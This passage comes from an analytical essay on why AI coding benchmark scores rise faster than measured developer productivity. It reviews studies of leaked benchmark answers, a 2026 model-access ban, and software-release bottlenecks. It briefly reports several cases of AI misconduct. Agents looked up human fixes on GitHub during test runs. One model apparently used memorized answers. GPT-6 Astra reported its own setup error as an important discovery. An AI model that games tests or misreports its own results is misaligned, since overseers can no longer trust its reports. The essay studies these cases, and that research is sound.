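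Faults like these make models look worse than they are, which also exaggerates METR's gap. As an extreme case, suppose that agents had written working fixes for all of the faulty issues, the tests had wrongly failed every one, and reviewers would have accepted half. Acceptance would rise by about eight points, or 12 after the adjustment for the human baseline, which would halve the gap to about 12 points.

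Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. OpenAI first noticed them when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth about six percentage points on the benchmark. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to a later version of the project that had added a parameter of that name, and its solution used the parameter.

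OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out anything they had memorized. OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. All three tested models reproduced the human fix or exact details of the task in at least some cases. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to reproduce the fix, down to the line numbers.

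OpenAI concludes that higher scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. If so, leaks and over-practice would create a trend gap as well as a level gap. The audit is good evidence that leaks raised scores, but it covered three models of similar age, so it can't establish that exposure was growing. OpenAI also published examples without estimating what share of the tasks each model remembered, and leaked answers don't show that models had over-practised on similar tasks. The leaks do make METR's results more worrying, because a model that remembers the human fix remembers code that maintainers have already approved. Maintainers might accept even fewer of its fixes for new issues.

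OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and more realistic. Scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. If 30% are broken, a model that scores 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, or about 10% of the benchmark. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the whole benchmark, which is nearly enough to account for those passes without any leaks. A model could also have guessed or memorized what the hidden tests required.

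Epoch AI has also changed its assessment of SWE-bench Verified. It had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, but its guide to how it runs the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels it "Flawed". Epoch runs the benchmark without giving agents access to the internet or the project's later history, because either could show them the human fix. METR discarded several of its 2025 runs in which agents had found human fixes on GitHub.

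### Tests built from real jobs

Better tests would remove these faults, but most benchmarks would still cover a narrow range of work. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which mathematics and coding account for about 40% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations make up 3.5% of US jobs.

OpenAI's GDPval covers more of the economy. It has 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, mostly office and professional work, and each task requires a finished product, such as a legal brief. Professionals write the tasks privately, which makes leaks less likely. Trained reviewers judge each result as a whole, which avoids the main weakness of unit tests. But Wan and colleagues estimate that producing the tasks cost more than $500,000.

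They tried to do something similar for less than $1,000. They sorted 4.5 million real conversations between people and chatbots by the kind of work involved, but found enough requests to test only 143 of the 2,087 work activities in the US government's occupational database. To cover the others, they had a language model play a worker in each job and invent requests. For activities that had tests of both kinds, the real and invented requests ranked models fairly similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings).

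Wan and colleagues also compared the invented requests with GDPval for the same occupations, and the average rank correlation was again 0.67. In most comparisons, the invented requests predicted GDPval results at least as well as general benchmarks did, although only seven of nine results were statistically significant. Tests that resemble a job therefore seem to be a somewhat better guide to performance on that job. But a rank correlation measures only how similarly two tests order the models. It would be unchanged if every model did half as well on real work as on the test, so it can't show whether performance drops on real work. A language model also graded the cheaper tests, and it may miss some of the same faults as an automated grader.

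The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, all of which clients had paid for. According to results quoted in a reader's comment on an Epoch AI article, the best agent from GPT-5's generation of models could fully automate 2.5% of the projects. About 46% of failed attempts were complete but below professional standard, and another 36% were unfinished or had unusable files. Agents available in late 2026 are far more capable, so the 2.5% is of historical interest. But it shows how low a score can be when the standard is work that a client would accept, even at a time when models were solving most of SWE-bench Verified.

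### Epoch AI's own staff tasks

Epoch AI tested six newer models on 11 tasks that its own employees do, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short research article. It judged the results by the standards it applies to staff (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the first results in October. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A task counts as automated only if a model meets every requirement, and Epoch would have sent back or revised every submission if an employee had handed it in. On 17 November, Hong reported that the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had also fallen short.

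A model that scores 65% may have met the easier requirements, so its score doesn't mean it can do 65% of the work. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers. This left 22% of the runs without an answer, which Astra reported as an important discovery about the models.

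An error like that is harmful because the report looks finished, and only a reader who knows how the experiment worked can see that the main finding was produced by the way the experiment was set up. A cluttered chart is easier to catch because the person who asked for it can see the problem at a glance.

The test also understates what AI can do at Epoch, because Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If an organisation removes tasks from a test once AI can do them, AI will keep failing the test even as it takes over more of the job. A fair record of progress would keep the old tasks and count them as passed.

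### Limits of the models or of their instructions

Each of METR's agents had one attempt and got no comments on it. Human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and the human changes in the baseline had already gone through that process. METR doesn't claim that its agents were incapable of satisfying the maintainers, and thinks that better prompts or a chance to respond to feedback would probably fix many of the problems.

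A model's test scores depend partly on its tools, token limits and software environment. When Epoch AI upgraded these for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the scores of the models it retested rose significantly. METR had used code changes generated before that upgrade. It guesses that a better setup would raise test scores and reviewers' acceptance rate by about the same amount, but it hasn't tested this.

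Instructions can't be the whole explanation, though. All five models in METR's study worked under a similar arrangement, yet GPT-5 wrote worse code than the Anthropic models, and Sonnet 4.5 wrote better code than Opus 4. Models also differ in how well they pick up unwritten standards from the surrounding project. Similarly, in a graphic-design task, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, but the model still produced a crowded chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

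The two kinds of refusal probably need different remedies. A project can list its formatting rules in a prompt, and an agent can follow them on every later task, so the effort of writing them is small when spread over hundreds of changes. Writing an instruction that would have stopped GPT-6 Astra from treating its own error as a discovery is much harder, because the writer would have had to foresee the error.

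Productivity depends on how much human time it takes to turn a rejected change into an accepted one. METR suggests a future study of how long agents and people each take to finish a change, including review and revision. An extra round of comments and checking matters little on a fix that would take two hours by hand, but it can cancel all the time saved on one that would take ten minutes.

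## Does a higher-scoring model get more work done?

Reviewers can judge whether a newer model writes better code, but not whether the people who use it get more done. Researchers can test this by giving people two models with different benchmark scores and comparing their work. This shows more directly than comparing AI with no AI whether higher scores lead to more productivity, because benchmarks also compare models. The result of a trial with a no-AI group also depends on the time and effort people spend writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. When both groups use AI in the same way, much of this affects them equally, so any difference in their work comes mostly from the models.

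Recruiting should be easier too, since nobody has to work without AI. One developer in the late-2025 trial told METR that doing too much by hand felt like walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

Comparing two models can reveal a trend gap but not a level gap. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, two hours with an older model and 66 minutes with a newer one. People work 1.8 times as fast with the newer model as with the older one, but they would still finish six minutes sooner by hand.

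### Thirteen models and 500 professionals

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating contracts with suppliers. Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 language models or no AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15 each. Experienced professionals graded the results out of seven, and a grade of five or more doubled the pay.

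People with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute than people without it, and their average grade was 3.9, compared with 3.3 for those without it. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8% (p ≈ 0.04), or about two minutes on a 25-minute task.

The 8% estimate may be too high. Merali dates each model by months since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and assigns people without AI to month zero. If the estimate includes those people, it partly measures the benefit of having any AI, and the benefit of a newer model alone would probably be smaller. The paper also attributes 56% of the yearly gain to the greater computing power used in training, but the estimated effect of computing power could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.31).

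The gain was larger for analysis and writing, at 10.7% a year. It was only 4.8%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for tasks that involved other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants had only a chat window with limited access to tools, so they had to do most of those steps themselves, however good the model was. Agents can now operate such software, so the 4.8% is probably a poor guide to the gain in late 2026.

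For the analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had the graders mark answers that the models produced by themselves. People working alone averaged 3.5.

| | With weaker models | With the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 3.3 to 3.7 | 5 to 6 |
| Person using AI | About 4.3 | About 4.3 |

People improved the answers of weaker models and made those of the strongest models worse. The grade for the AI's own answers rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, but the grade for people's work with the AI didn't rise. Anyone who tested only the models would have expected the quality of people's work to keep improving. This is a trend gap in quality, caused by how people used the models.

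Merali suggests that people settle for a fixed standard and can't improve an answer much better than their own. The pay scheme may have contributed, because a grade of six earned no more than a five. But grades averaged 4.3, so many people missed a bonus that the best models' own answers would usually have earned. Settling for "good enough" therefore can't be the whole reason. Some participants may have given the model only part of the task and got a worse answer to start with.

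The speed gains therefore came from people and AI working together, but almost none of the improvement in quality from one model to the next appeared in the work they produced together. In this experiment, the simplest way to benefit from a better model would have been to change less of what it wrote.

### A day of optimising code

In its November 2026 pilot, METR randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model further training) run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's final result in about 4.4 hours, which is the 1.8-fold speed-up mentioned earlier.

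Anthropic released these two models four months apart. At Merali's rate of 8% a year, four months of progress would save less than 3% of the time, whereas METR's participants saved 45%. Progress may have been faster in 2026, but the work was also very different. A better model has far more opportunity to help during a day of hard programming than during half an hour of office work in a chat window.

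The 1.8 is a ratio of times, so it doesn't measure how much better the final scripts were. Optimisation often brings large improvements early and small ones later. Suppose people with the older model cut a script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in their first 4.4 hours, and to 18 by the end of the day. If people with the newer model reached 18 minutes after 4.4 hours, they would count as 1.8 times as fast, though their script would run only two minutes faster than the other group's at that point. Someone who needs the fastest possible script might value those two minutes highly, but most users would barely notice them.

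The task also resembled a benchmark, because the goal was clear, everyone had the same problem, and a computer could measure the script's running time. Nobody could hold back tasks, as developers had in METR's late-2025 trial. But with only one task, the result could reflect a particular strength of Fable 5 in optimising code. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full papers, and presented it mainly as a test of the method.

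People at work, however, choose many of their own tasks. Researchers have to observe that kind of work directly to find out what a better model adds to it.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a US export-control directive cut off every customer's access to it until 1 July. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used this as a natural experiment, since the ban changed which model people could use regardless of what they wanted.

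Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally adds a line to its work that names the model. Some developers include this line in the public descriptions of their pull requests. Hua used these lines to identify 297 developers who worked with Fable 5 during its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who worked with Opus 4.8 and didn't appear to have used Fable 5.

During those three days, 82% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests named that model. During the ban, fewer than 1% did, and 75% named Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported scores of 80.0% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended and later rejected. If benchmark scores predict how much work people finish, these users should have finished less during the ban.

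A before-and-after comparison could mislead because other things change from week to week, so Hua used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in another. Suppose Fable 5 users merged 94% of their pull requests before the ban and 91% during it, while the rate for developers who hadn't used Fable 5 fell from 92% to 90%. The first group's rate fell three points and the second's fell two, so the estimated effect of losing Fable 5 is a drop of one point. This method works only if the two groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

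The study's version has four periods instead of two:

merged = developer + day + b₀ × before release + b₁ × first three days + b₃ × after return + error

"Merged" is 1 if a pull request went into the project within seven days, and 0 otherwise. The developer term accounts for lasting differences between people, and the day term accounts for anything that affected everyone on a given day. The three b terms apply only to Fable 5 users and compare each period with the ban. The main estimate is the average of b₁ and b₃, which cover the two periods when those users could use Fable 5.

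Developers' merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers didn't use Fable 5 for everything, so Hua also estimated an effect of +2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0) for the pull requests where they did use it.

The remaining term, b₀, is a check. Nobody had Fable 5 before its release or during the ban, so b₀ should be close to zero. The estimate was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with zero but further from it than the main result, so the ban alone isn't enough to reliably detect an effect of two or three points.

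### Upgrades that people chose

Hua also studied upgrades between February and September 2026, comparing each developer's pull requests in the week before a new model's release with those in the week after. The main analysis combined five upgrades, covering 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests. The newer models scored between 5 and 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. These are the results for the ban and the upgrades:

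| Outcome | With access to Fable 5 | After an upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days | +1.4 points (−1.4 to +4.3) | −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) |
| Merged within an hour | 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8) | +0.8 points (−2.1 to +3.8) |
| Pull requests merged per week | Not estimated | +2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%) |
| Failed an automated check | Not estimated | +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0) |

The figures for merging within an hour and for weekly merges after an upgrade are relative to developers who didn't switch models, and they include a sixth upgrade.

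Developers chose when to upgrade, so this evidence is weaker in one respect than the evidence from the ban. People who switch within a week of a release may be unusually good with new tools, but that should make the new models look better. A fault in Claude Code in April also affected the first of the five upgrades. Merge rates fell slightly among developers who didn't switch, so the new models probably didn't cause all of the 0.9-point drop.

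The study also shows that ranking models by merge rate alone can be misleading. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8, the weaker model, and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the difference shrank from 2.6 points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that the original ranking mostly reflected who had used each model and on which projects.

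### How much the null result rules out

In the week before upgrading, developers merged about 95% of their pull requests within seven days, and 84% of the developers merged all of theirs. Even a perfect model could have raised that rate by only about five percentage points. Some of the remaining pull requests probably went unmerged for reasons no model could fix, such as a developer changing their mind about a feature.

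Hua therefore looked at outcomes with more room to improve. Developers had merged only about 77% of pull requests within an hour, and this share didn't clearly change. The merge rate also didn't clearly change among developers who had left at least one pull request unmerged the week before, but that estimate is too imprecise to be very informative (−1.3 points, with an interval from −6.9 to +4.3).

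A harder problem is that a merge usually meant only that the developer who proposed the change was satisfied. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the ban study, developers merged 95% of the accepted changes themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The typical change was merged less than half an hour after it was proposed. If Fable 5 wrote better code than Opus 4.8, independent maintainers like those in METR's review might have noticed, but a developer who merges almost everything would have the same merge rate with either model.

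Reversals were far too rare to show which model wrote better code. Developers reversed only 17 of the Fable 5 users' 5,878 merged changes within 30 days. The study would also have missed any bad code that developers repaired with ordinary changes.

Three days is also very little time to learn what a new model can do. When Fable 5 returned, its early users named it on only 27% of their pull requests. Until 7 July, subscribers could use no more than half of their weekly limit on it, and Anthropic had just released another model, Sonnet 5. Cost may have mattered too. In July, Fable 5 accounted for 8% of spending on Anthropic's models by customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, compared with 28% for Opus 4.8. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reported these figures and took them as support for the idea that Fable 5's cost had made it less popular.

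The ban study also covers only a small part of these developers' work, because only about 7% of their pull requests during the ban had a line crediting Claude. For the rest, the public record doesn't show which AI they used, if any. When Hua included all their pull requests, the estimated benefit of access to Fable 5 was +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3), but most of that work had no visible link to Fable 5 even when it was available. Giving each developer equal weight in this larger sample produced an estimate of +3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). This was the only version of the main estimate that was statistically significant, and with so many versions, one such result could be chance.

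These objections make the merge rate a poor test of whether Fable 5 was more useful. The number of pull requests merged per week is a better test because it has no upper limit. If a new model lets people finish the same work faster, they could use the time saved to finish more.

METR's pilot gives a rough idea of how large that increase might be. Opus 4.6 scored 53.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, so METR's two models were about 27 points apart, and people worked 1.8 times as fast with the better one. The five upgrades in the main analysis averaged about 11 points. If every point multiplied speed by the same factor, 11 points would make people about 27% faster. This is only a rough estimate, because benchmark points don't measure speed. But weekly merged work rose by just 2.4%, and the top of the interval is 10.2%. Either the gain in METR's pilot doesn't extend to most of what these developers were doing,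 or they used the time they saved for something other than more pull requests.

Small gains can still add up. Anthropic upgraded Opus four times between mid-April and late September. If each upgrade added 2.4% to merged work, the four together would add about 10%. At 10.2% each, they would add 47%. The title of Hua's paper is therefore too strong. The study found no clear sign that a higher-scoring model got more work done, and its results make a large immediate jump unlikely, but they don't rule out steady growth over several releases.

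### Are people delegating only easy work?

One of Hua's two explanations for the result is that developers mostly give AI work that older models can already do. A new model's extra ability then goes unused, as the explanation based on old habits predicts.

The formula for expected time used earlier, p + (1 − q)T, shows how much this could matter. Suppose again that a task takes 60 minutes by hand, that prompting, waiting and checking take 36, and that a new model raises the success rate on two kinds of task:

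| Task | Success rate, old model to new | Expected minutes, old model to new | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% to 97% | 39 to 38 | 3% |
| Hard | 40% to 70% | 72 to 54 | 25% |

A sensible developer with the old model would do the hard task by hand, since trying AI first takes longer on average. The new model saves time on that task, but a developer who keeps doing it by hand won't discover this and will see only the 3% gain on easy tasks.

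The near-perfect merge rate fits this explanation, but it could also mean that developers accept almost anything. Better evidence is that people didn't seem to give the new models different work. After developers upgraded, the length of their pull-request descriptions and the number of files mentioned changed little relative to those of developers who hadn't switched. The share of pull requests labelled as new features also changed little. These are indirect signs of difficulty, since a hard bug can have a short description. Hua also cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, who said they mostly gave Claude tasks that were easy to check and where a mistake would do little harm.

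*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a similar pattern in later models, with Fable 5.2 not noticeably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes but worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 as the default. A developer who follows that advice may get little extra from Fable 5.2 on a typical day but a great deal on a few difficult jobs, and those gains would barely change a count of merged pull requests.

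### Or are benchmarks testing the wrong work?

The other explanation is that benchmarks don't represent what developers do. SWE-Bench Pro, like SWE-bench Verified, checks only whether code passes tests, so a model could improve at it without becoming much more useful to developers, who also have to interpret vague requests and respond to reviews.

The size of the improvement also depends on the benchmark. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 10.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, 6.4 on SWE-bench Verified and only 1.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of hard tasks in a command-line interface. The Terminal-Bench figure is hard to interpret because Fable 5 handed the task to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal in about one in five runs. The lead on SWE-Bench Pro is unlikely to be due to chance, since Hua calculates an interval of 6.4 to 15.2 points for it. But sampling error isn't the only reason to doubt the result,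 because many of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

Tests of finished work don't settle the question either. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5.5 stayed slightly ahead of Fable 5.2 on two benchmarks where a judge evaluates the finished work. Those results alone would suggest that Fable 5.2 offers no advantage in real work, but it made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, which is built from paid freelance projects.

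### What would separate the two explanations

METR's pilot favours the explanation that people delegate easy work. METR assigned the task, so participants couldn't choose an easy one, and the higher-scoring model saved them a lot of time. This is hard to reconcile with the view that higher benchmark scores don't matter to people who work with AI.

The support is modest, because even someone who distrusts benchmarks would expect a higher-scoring model to do well on a clearly defined task with a measurable result. The two models in the pilot were also much further apart than Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and METR measured time, while Hua counted merges. If METR had recorded only whether each participant ended the day with a faster script, nearly everyone in both groups might have succeeded, and the two models would have looked equally good.

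The explanations make different predictions only for hard tasks in real projects:

| Kind of work | If people delegate only easy work | If benchmarks test the wrong work |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks people already give to AI | Newer model helps little | Newer model helps little |
| Hard, clearly defined tasks that a program can score | Newer model helps a lot | Newer model helps a lot |
| Hard, vaguely defined tasks in people's own projects | Newer model helps a lot | Newer model helps little |

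Hua's study belongs mostly in the top row and METR's pilot in the middle one. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's tasks come closest to the bottom row. But Epoch didn't measure how long its staff would need to finish the work with each model, and a model that falls short of Hong's standard for an employee can still save its user several hours.

If people are delegating only easy work to models, they could gain a lot by delegating harder tasks, and the gap between benchmark and productivity growth would shrink as they did. If benchmarks test the wrong work, people who delegated harder tasks would waste time on failed attempts, and the gap would remain until models improved at the parts of the job that benchmarks leave out.

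Researchers could test this by asking developers to list tasks from their own projects that they would normally give to AI, and harder ones they would normally do themselves. They would randomly assign each task to the older or the newer model, then record how much human time it took until a maintainer, who didn't know which model the developer had used, accepted the result. Developers would first need a few weeks of practice with both models, and would have to commit to finishing every task, including those on which the AI failed. If the newer model saved much more time on the harder list, the main problem would be which tasks people delegate. If it saved little time on either list, despite a large lead on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark would be a poor guide to that kind of work.

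## From code written to software released

Hua's study covered work only up to the merge. After that, someone still has to combine the change with other work, test it and publish a new version, and then people have to find the software and decide to use it. If AI mostly speeds up the writing of code, people may get much less extra software than benchmark scores suggest, even if the scores are accurate.

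### Gains at six stages

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the study that MIT Sloan summarised, measured AI's effect at six stages of software production for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They combined public records of the developers' work with internal Microsoft data on who used Copilot. They estimated separate effects for autocomplete, for agents that a developer supervises as they work, and for agents that work alone and return a finished pull request. Together, the three kinds of tool had these effects:

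| Stage | Weekly output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The totals are sums of separate estimates. For commits, autocomplete added 36%, supervised agents 109% and autonomous agents 34%, for a total of about 180%. But the autocomplete figure comes from people who subscribed in 2022, and the other two come from people who started using agents in 2025. The researchers never observed one group going from no AI to all three tools.

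Each estimate is also an average of individual percentage changes, so it gives people who code occasionally as much weight as people who code all day. Suppose one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. This matters here because supervised agents raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and by 62% for the most active quarter. Using raw counts, Demirer and colleagues found that the most active tenth made only 12% more commits. The tenth who had published the most releases published no more than before. Total output therefore rose by much less than 180%.

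### How they chose the comparison group

Developers often try a new tool just as they start a lot of work, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the tool with the extra work. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly busy one year earlier and had never visibly used any of the tools. For a developer who first used Claude Code on 10 September 2025, the researchers looked at people who had opened a pull request on 10 September 2024 and picked the one whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's. Where they knew only when someone had subscribed to a tool, they matched by week.

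They went back a year because a developer who seemed not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately. As in Hua's study, the estimated effect is the adopter's change in output minus the comparison person's. Here, each change is a percentage of that person's average output before the adoption date. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

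Several checks support the method. The two groups' output moved in parallel before adoption. The estimate for autocomplete, 11% more pull requests, falls inside the interval of 6% to 46% from Cui and colleagues' randomised trials of the same tool. Demirer and colleagues also applied the method to two products without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages software to run the same way on any computer). GitHub Pro had no clear lasting effect. Docker users were still making 23% more commits after half a year, possibly because Docker does help. Even if that 23% came entirely from people adopting Docker at busy times, the same bias would explain only a small part of the 109% increase estimated for supervised agents.

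People who adopted Docker changed 183% more lines of code, made 23% more commits and published 12% more releases, so their gains also shrank towards the end of the process. The 12% increase in releases is not far below the 20% for supervised agents, though some of the Docker adopters may have been using AI too, since they adopted Docker in 2025. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 18 percentage points, which includes zero. AI's effect on commits is therefore much better established than its effect on releases.

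Other differences remain uncontrolled. Someone may adopt an agent because they are about to start a new project, and a match based on past commits can't detect that. Anything else that changed on GitHub between 2024 and 2025 also counts as an effect of AI. The data cover only public projects. In those projects, the researchers could identify 24% of the people using autonomous agents, although they could see 73% of what those people did with them.

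The figures for commits and releases also come from different samples. To calculate a percentage change in releases, the researchers needed developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before adoption, which left 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code users and excluded everyone publishing software for the first time. These developers were probably more active than average, and more active developers gained less at the earlier stages, so the change of sample may explain some of the drop from 180% to 30%.

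### Why a gain might shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which software passes through the six stages in order, starting with writing lines of code. At each later stage, someone has to do further work on the output of the previous one, for example by fitting changes together, reviewing a pull request or deciding what goes into a release. AI can make that person more productive, or do the work and leave a person to check it. Software still needs human work to get through any stage that AI hasn't completely automated.

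The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily code and review can replace each other. If every pull request needs exactly one hour of review, σ is zero, and extra pull requests are useless without extra review hours. If σ is above one, more code can largely make up for a shortage of review. If σ is between zero and one, more code helps a little, but less and less as review becomes scarce.

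Suppose output at one stage rises by a factor of A while human effort at the next stage stays the same. Output at the next stage then rises by a factor of:

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage's output depends on the stage below. For small changes, 1% more output from the stage below raises this stage's output by θ%.

Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, for illustration, and output at one stage rises 2.8-fold, as commits did, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × 2.8^(−3) + 0.5, or about 0.523. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.24, so the next stage produces 24% more. If the first stage's output rose without limit, A^ρ would approach zero and the result would approach 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26.

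In this example, almost all of the possible gain has already happened. Doubling commits again, to 5.6 times the original number, would add less than two percentage points at the next stage. Such a bottleneck produces a trend gap in output even if the benchmarks are accurate, because models keep getting better at a stage that no longer limits the total. If AI also made people's effort at the next stage 1.5 times as productive, output would rise by 80% instead of 24%.

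The ceiling depends heavily on σ. With θ at 0.5, unlimited output from the stage below can add at most 26% if σ is 0.25, 100% if it is 0.5 and 700% if it is 0.75. Demirer and colleagues estimated σ and θ by finding the values that best reproduced the effects of autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines. They got σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75, and assumed that both are the same at every stage. Applying the formula one stage at a time gives the model's figures below. The figures for agents are the gains the model would predict if agents, like autocomplete, had helped only with writing lines.

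| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Supervised agents, measured | Supervised agents, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | Starting point | +741% | Starting point |
| Files | +51% | +54% | +187% | +58% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% | +20% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +26% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | +9% |

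The model fits the autocomplete data well, but fitting five numbers with two adjustable ones is a weak test, and Demirer and colleagues call the exercise only suggestive. The estimate of σ also relies heavily on the first step, where a 228% gain in lines becomes a 51% gain in files. If AI leads people to write longer code for the same purpose, that step exaggerates the loss and makes the estimate of σ too low. Demirer and colleagues think this doesn't apply to autocomplete because developers accept or reject every suggestion, but developers can still accept wordy ones.

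Under the model's fitted values, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%, but supervised agents raised them by 20%. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help at later stages, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer. That is plausible, but it makes the model hard to refute, because a gain that shrinks as much as predicted supports the bottleneck explanation, while a smaller shrinkage can be attributed to AI easing the bottleneck.

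### Weak links in the whole economy

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published the O-ring theory of production, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The theory holds that when a product depends on many tasks, one done badly can ruin the value of all the others. Economists call such tasks weak links.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has applied this idea to automation. If machines do tasks that account for a share s of spending, and do them in unlimited quantities, total output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s). This is the ceiling from Demirer and colleagues' formula with σ = 0.5 and s in place of θ. If software were 2% of the economy, unlimited software would make the economy only about 2% richer. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices extremely fast while people still have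 to decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth to accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

Economic models with weak links can produce very cautious forecasts. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built one of the US economy and used it to simulate the coming decades. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their results that output is 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey thinks economists and AI researchers disagree about growth largely because economists treat bottlenecks as serious constraints.

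Demirer and colleagues' data can't settle that argument. They show what happened when AI sped up some stages of making software, but a forecast for 2040 depends on how soon AI can do the remaining stages and the work in other industries.

### More apps, but no more use

A release on GitHub may never reach anyone except other programmers. Demirer and colleagues therefore also counted new products in four software marketplaces.

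| Marketplace | New products per month |
|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 from 2023 to early 2025; about 100,000 by April 2026 |
| Google Play | Falling to about 42,000 in January 2025; about 60,000 by mid-2026 |
| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | About 5,000 in 2023; about 13,000 by mid-2026 |
| SourceForge (mostly desktop software) | No acceleration |

The timing roughly matches the spread of coding agents, though Chrome extensions began to increase in 2024, before agents were common. There is no comparison group, and some of the new apps may have been built because people wanted AI products, whether or not AI made them easier to build.

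For the first three marketplaces, the researchers also measured total use of each month's new products in their first three months. They counted downloads for Android and Chrome, and ratings for Apple, which doesn't publish download numbers. Total use stayed roughly flat on Apple and Android and fell on Chrome, where it was already falling before agents arrived. A larger share of new products also attracted very few users. The share of Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

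Some users may well have found an app they preferred among the extra ones, even though total use didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude otherwise, because apps that suited people better would have attracted at least a few users. But the share of new Apple apps that reached ten ratings fell only from 21% to 14%, so more apps reached ten ratings than before if the number of new apps rose by more than half. By spring 2026, the number of new apps had at least doubled.

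The counts also miss much of what programmers do. Improvements to existing apps aren't counted as new apps, and a tool that someone builds for their own company or household may never appear in a store. The marketplace data are good evidence that the large increase in new apps hasn't produced a matching rise in use, but they provide little evidence about the value of AI-assisted programming as a whole.

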